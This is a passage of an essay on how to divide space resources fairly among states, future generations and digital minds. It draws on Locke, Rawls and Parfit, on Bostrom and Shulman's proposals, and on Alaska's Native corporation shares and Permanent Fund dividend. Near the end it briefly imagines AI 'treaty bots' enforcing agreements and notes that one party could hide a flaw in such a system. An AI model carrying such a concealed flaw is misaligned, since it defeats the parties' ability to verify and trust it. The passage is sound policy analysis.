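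The bidders also cannot rival the government that sells them the rights. If Chevron won every block in the Gulf, it would be richer but would still have to obey American law. A state that won the best star systems might become stronger than the body that awarded them. The evidence on incumbents probably understates the danger, because it comes from markets where a government can limit what any company owns.

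The American government wants high prices for leases and spectrum licenses, and the companies want low ones, so the government has a reason to look for collusion. In space, North and South could be both the sellers and the bidders, which would leave no separate seller with that reason. Coase's analysis also assumes a single owner who wants money, and it is unclear what North and South would pay with, since everything on Earth is worth so little compared with what they would be buying.

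Leases that expire work well in the Gulf because the company leaves and someone else can move in, but nobody could evict settlers from a distant star when their lease ran out.

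## Holding tranches back for future generations and digital minds

The FCC paid television stations $10.05 billion at auction for frequencies it had once given away. People who arrive after the parties have divided space would similarly have to buy it from its owners, and most couldn't afford to. The parties could prevent this by keeping part of the remainder for people who do not exist yet, including digital minds.

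### Grounds for leaving something

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that people can come to own part of the unowned world by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Someone who drinks from a river does the next drinker no harm, because a whole river remains. If "others" includes people not yet born, this condition counts against dividing all of space at once, which would leave them nothing. Dividing only the solar system first would easily leave enough, but what remained would arguably not be as good, since every other star is years away from Earth.

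Read literally, Locke's condition is impossible to meet forever. If each generation takes a fixed amount, a finite remainder runs out. If each takes a tenth of what is left, the tenth generation gets 39% as much as the first, and the hundredth gets 0.003%. Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state Forethought borrowed, therefore read the condition more weakly, as letting people take what they like as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. People who owned every galaxy could perhaps meet this weaker condition by offering newcomers a comfortable life.

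John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, including which generation they belonged to. He thought they would want each generation to save something for the next, but only until society had secured just institutions. This supports leaving later societies enough for a decent start, though it doesn't obviously support leaving them as many galaxies as we take.

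Rawls worried that poor early generations would go without so that richer later ones could have more. Saving space requires unusually little sacrifice, because nobody alive can use a galaxy that is billions of years away. If it stays unallocated, they lose only what they could have sold it for, so even a weak duty to save might justify a large reserve. However, the reserve would be a real loss to parties who want as many galaxies as possible.

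*The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to hold tranches back. Almost every society has made serious moral errors, and digital minds that we create while settling space would be bound by our errors. If that is right, later minds need a say in how to divide the remainder as well as a share of it.

### People who owe their existence to the division

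The main objection is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, somebody else would have been born. Dividing the universe would affect who moves where and who meets whom, and within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born.

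Suppose the parties divide everything at once, and Ada is born 300 years later with no share but a life worth living. If the parties had kept a reserve, Ada would never have existed. The division therefore hasn't made her worse off, and it is hard to say whom it has wronged.

Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". They point out that a strict version of this view gives no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people would find hard to accept.

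Parfit himself replied that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, it is better if those who live have better lives. This principle is less helpful when the numbers differ, as they could by many orders of magnitude in space. Parfit looked for a principle that covered such cases and admitted that he hadn't found one.

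Ada could also complain that she has less than a fair share of something nobody made, whether or not she would have existed under a fairer rule. Similarly, a person born into slavery can object to it even if their parents would never have met as free people.

The most useful reply for a staged division is Shulman and Bostrom's observation that the non-identity problem no longer applies once the minds in question exist. If the tranche is still undivided in year 300, Ada exists by then, and a share makes her better off than she would be without it. The problem therefore casts doubt on one reason for keeping a reserve, but not on giving newcomers a share of it. Parties who hold space back for another reason, such as option value, don't have to solve the problem first.

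It also has less force for some digital minds. An engineer could store a mind as a file and start it in 300 years under either division. The same mind would exist in both cases and could be worse off in one of them.

### How much to leave

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which on Ord's figures is between a million and 100 million stars. They see a weaker case for existing humanity to control a significant fraction, such as 10%. They suggest that dead people might count too, with perhaps more than 1% of humanity's allocation.

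These figures would leave up to 90% for later arrivals. In their earlier paper, the two compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They think ordinary people might find the last option at least 90% as good as humans getting everything. On Ord's lowest count of stars, it would still give each person alive now about 12 million stars. That would suit the many people who gain little from more resources once they have plenty, but someone who values each extra star as much as the last would lose 99.99% of what they hoped for.

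A guaranteed share per head is safe only while the population stays small. If "everybody" included digital minds, guaranteeing each a quadrillionth of the universe would use it all up once there were a quadrillion claimants. A billion minds would reach that number in 20 doublings.

### When claimants can copy themselves

Suppose North and South have 1,000 people each and agree to divide a tranche of 30 star systems equally per head, so each state expects 15. Before the release, North makes nine digital copies of each of its citizens. It now has 10,000 of the 11,000 claimants, so its share rises to 10/11, or about 27 systems, and South gets fewer than three.

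If South does the same, both states again get 15 systems, but each claimant gets a tenth as much. An equal share per head becomes Tullock's contest when anyone can pay to create more claimants, so the two states could spend up to half the tranche's value on making copies. Human populations can also grow to claim a larger share, but more slowly. At 2% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 116 years, so century-long rounds would already reward large families.

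Shulman and Bostrom find the same problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to live. Paying according to benefit is no safer for humans, because it would favour digital minds if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating the strong claim of a single mind that benefits enormously from resources with the combined claims of a great many ordinary minds. The distinction matters for a share rule because equal shares per head ignore how much a mind can benefit, so they are vulnerable only to minds being copied.

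Shulman and Bostrom doubt that people would let one another reproduce without limit. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would restrict the practice or go bankrupt. So they think similar limits on digital minds could be fair.

### Remedies for copying

To compare the possible limits, suppose there are also 1,000 new digital minds that independent companies designed from scratch and that belong to neither state. The table shows who gets the 30 systems after North has made its 9,000 copies.

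| Rule | North and its copies | South | New minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copies and their original count as one claimant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A third of the tranche for minds created since the last round | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Only people alive at the signing count | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Whoever creates a mind must endow it | 15 | 15 | 0, though their makers owe them something |

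The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue proposed counting copies as one claimant, which gives the most even result here. But suppose a woman copies herself at 30 and the two then live apart for 50 years. They have different friends and memories, and it seems odd to make them share one claim because they had the same childhood. Bostrom and Shulman hold that even two identical runs of a program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, so each copy has its own welfare.

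Copies that share one claim need not be poor. An equal share of the Sun's output, split among a million copies, would give each about 30 million times the power a person uses today. A more serious weakness is that North could evade the rule by altering each copy slightly or building loyal minds from scratch, and the treaty would have to define how different two minds must be to count as two.

A fixed fraction for each generation limits how much newcomers can take from earlier claimants, but not how much they can take from one another. In the table, North's copies take nine of the ten systems meant for new minds. The rule would also give a generation of a million minds as much as one of a trillion, and it is unclear what counts as a generation among minds that never die.

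A cut-off date in the past removes any reason to make copies, but it also excludes everyone the reserve is for. A date in the future invites a rush to create minds before it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings alike in function and experience have the same moral status however they came to exist, and a mind that starts running a minute after the deadline is as deserving as one that starts a minute before. But they allow that beings with equal status may sometimes be treated differently. For example, illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power, so that nobody gains by making them. A moving cut-off, such as requiring claimants to have existed for 50 years before each release, would eventually let newcomers in and make copying slower and more expensive, though not impossible.

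Making creators pay is simpler. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. North's copies would then live off North's 15 systems, and North would gain nothing from South by making them. But a mind whose maker broke the rule or went bankrupt would have nothing, through no fault of its own. Makers could also easily keep the bond small by designing minds that need little. Shulman and Bostrom mention that engineers could design a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Its maker could presumably endow it for almost nothing.

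Trustees could hold part of each tranche and decide later which minds qualify. The table leaves out this option because the result would depend on their decisions. Suppose they must choose between a plan for a trillion simple, contented minds and a plan for a billion minds with richer lives, and either plan would use the whole tranche. The group they reject can't object because it will never exist, and the group they choose will probably be grateful, especially if someone designed it to be. Bostrom and Shulman think we should try not to make minds that will probably suffer, even ones that would be glad to exist. That is a sensible rule for trustees, but it doesn't settle which of these two plans to choose.

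Having creators endow the minds they make seems the best protection against copying, since it covers new minds loyal to their creators as well as exact copies. It would need a separate fund for minds whose creators left them nothing, and a way to stop creators from disowning their minds to make them eligible for that fund.

All these rules require somebody to decide which machines count as claimants. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. A generous test would let a company run huge numbers of programs that feel nothing and collect shares on their behalf, while a strict test could exclude minds that matter. Forethought suggests that people might give AI systems welfare rights, and economic rights under which an AI would own itself and be paid for its work. Such an AI could buy a share of space without anyone granting it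 one. This would help AIs that earn well, but not those whose wages barely cover their running costs because they compete with copies of themselves.

### Alaska Natives born after 1971

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act divided land and money among people alive on 18 December 1971, and Alaska Natives have argued ever since about those born later. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair 2016) explains that the act extinguished Native land claims in the state. In return, new Native-owned corporations received $962.5 million and title to 44 million acres. Each eligible person who enrolled got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and villagers got another 100 in a village corporation. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* reports that about 74,000 people had enrolled by 1973. Holders can't sell these shares, but they can leave them to heirs or give them to close relatives.

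The deadline also excluded some people who were alive in 1971. Many villages had poor telephone service or none, many residents spoke little English, and soldiers serving in Vietnam had little chance of enrolling in time. In 1988 Congress let the corporations issue shares to people who had missed enrolment and to Natives born later, and in 1992 it extended this to descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry. Existing shareholders had to approve issuing the new shares, by a majority of the shares voted at a meeting.

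Blair found that six of the twelve remaining regional corporations had admitted people born after 1971 as shareholders, and White's more recent count is nine. Village corporations have been slower: *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reported that only about half a dozen of more than 150 had issued new shares, partly because the process requires expensive lawyers and actuaries. One village corporation, Kuukpik, debated for six years before acting.

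New shares cost the first holders more when a corporation pays large dividends. At Afognak Native Corporation, 100 shares paid about $20,000 a year in 2021, so dilution could cost them a lot. A former board member opposed new shares because the original holders had given up early dividends to build the business. According to Alaska history pages from LPSD, the Arctic Slope corporation kept its dividends from falling by increasing its profits. The same pages report that NANA was adding about 275 children a year, which made each cheque smaller than it would otherwise have been, but many families received more in total.

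A rough calculation for the Bristol Bay Native Corporation (BBNC) shows why. Its shareholders voted in October 2025 to admit descendants, an idea that more than 70% of respondents had supported in an earlier poll (BBNC 2024). White reports that about 12,000 people hold around 45 original shares each, or roughly 540,000 in total. About 12,000 people can apply for the new stock, and two-thirds of them already hold some shares through gifts or inheritance. BBNC gives each descendant 20 new shares, so full enrolment would add about 240,000.

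If the total payout stayed the same and every share earned the same dividend, the dividend per share would fall by 31%. With 100 new shares each, it would have fallen by 69%. A holder with 45 shares and no children would lose 31% of their income from the corporation, while a household with 45 shares and two eligible children would gain 31%. BBNC says in *The Details* that it aims to avoid any cut for current shareholders, which on these assumptions would require it to pay out 44% more.

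Corporations have found other ways to soften the cost. Many give descendants shares that return to the corporation when the holder dies, so it can reissue them. Sealaska gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares when it admitted descendants in 2007. Some corporations authorise enough stock for 2,000 newcomers and then reconsider, which amounts to releasing shares in tranches.

Leaving the later-born to inherit shares spreads ownership, but unevenly. Supporters say it is fair because it doesn't dilute anyone's shares. KTOO's *Alaska Legislature considers exempting some Native corporations from public disclosure* (2026) notes that shareholders who split their holdings among descendants are pushing more corporations past 500 shareholders. But some heirs still miss out on benefits that original shareholders receive. The Anchorage Daily News interviewed Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four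 who had inherited 10 shares in his village corporation. He couldn't get a plot for a house through its programme for original shareholders, although the corporation owned 340 square miles around his town.

Under the settlement, the twelve regional corporations must share 70% of their timber and mineral revenue in proportion to the number of shareholders originally enrolled in each. A corporation that admits thousands of descendants therefore gets no more from the other eleven. The new shareholders dilute only the shares of its existing members, who must first agree to admit them. Under the same rule in space, North could make as many copies as it liked and still receive 15 systems. New minds that belonged to neither state would need a fraction of their own.

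Alaska's example is encouraging because the first shareholders often did vote to share. But the newcomers there were their children and grandchildren, and North's citizens may care much less about digital minds that a company built. Alaska's electorate also changed as original shareholders died or gave shares to younger relatives, who could then vote. If the first recipients of space never died and never gave anything away, newcomers would have to wait for those recipients to change their minds.

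### Dividends that rose with length of residence

Alaska also tried to favour early arrivals when it distributed its oil money. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues to go into a Permanent Fund. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay part of the fund's earnings to residents. Each adult would receive one unit for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. At $50 a unit, a one-year resident would get $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050.

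Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down the scheme by eight votes to one. Alaska had argued that the payments encouraged people to stay, encouraged prudent management of the fund, and recognised residents' past contributions. The Court replied that the first two aims did not justify paying people for years before the law existed, and that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate state purpose. It feared that similar laws would divide citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". Alaska then paid a $1,000 dividend to everyone who had lived there for at least six months.

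A space treaty with the same formula would favour its founders far more. In year 1,000, someone who had been there from the start would have 1,000 units for every one held by a person who arrived the previous year. The Court's objection to rewarding people merely for arriving earlier seems sound for space, since the first claimants would have done nothing to make the galaxies. The objection doesn't rule out every reward for past work, because people who had paid to guard the remainder would have a better claim.

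The ruling is only a partial precedent, because it rests on American constitutional law, which would not govern a treaty between countries. Even in Alaska, it applies to the state's dividend and not to the Native corporations, which Congress allowed to exclude people by date of birth. Equal shares per person are also workable in Alaska because its population can't grow tenfold between payments, as a population of digital minds might.

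### Who speaks for absent claimants

When a release needs the parties' agreement, many of the people with most at stake may not exist yet to object. The Zobels, by contrast, could sue because they already lived in Alaska. At BBNC, only existing voting shareholders could decide whether to admit descendants. In an interview with the journalist Sullivan, an Alaska Native mother asked who would have the votes in a hundred years, once the original shareholders were gone.

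Somebody could vote on behalf of future generations and digital minds. Under Alaska's rules, an adult custodian votes a child's shares if the corporation gives minors a vote at all. Blair says that when a child is in state care, the state should never vote the child's shares, although it may return a blank form so that the meeting has a quorum. That caution seems wise for space too, since North could claim to speak for billions of future minds and then vote for whatever suited North.

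Some governments have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament had a commissioner from 2001 but let the post lapse after one term. Hungary set up an ombudsman in 2008 and a few years later made it a junior post within a larger office. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't overrule them. An advocate who depends on the people they are meant to restrain is unlikely to stop them when the stakes are high.

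A legal rule that nobody can easily change may protect absent people better than an advocate can. Under Alaska's constitution, the state can only invest the Permanent Fund's principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, but he couldn't spend the principal. The money saved for future Alaskans, who had no vote, was therefore better protected than the dividend paid to current ones.

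Bostrom and Shulman imagine AI systems, which they call treaty bots, that could enforce an agreement indefinitely, including protections for a minority. Two parties who didn't trust each other might build one together. This would fail if either could hide a flaw from the other, and future generations and digital minds who were absent when it was built would have no engineer of their own to check for flaws.

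A more modest arrangement would reserve a fraction of each tranche for newcomers in the original treaty and give trustees a veto over any attempt to reduce that fraction. The trustees shouldn't be able to block the release of a tranche, or they could keep everyone out in the name of people who might never exist. Once digital minds existed, they could elect the trustees, but their votes would need the same protection against copying as the shares. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to split their vote with the copies. That wouldn't cover new minds that someone had designed to vote a particular way, so the treaty would also have to limit how many trustees any one maker's creations could elect.
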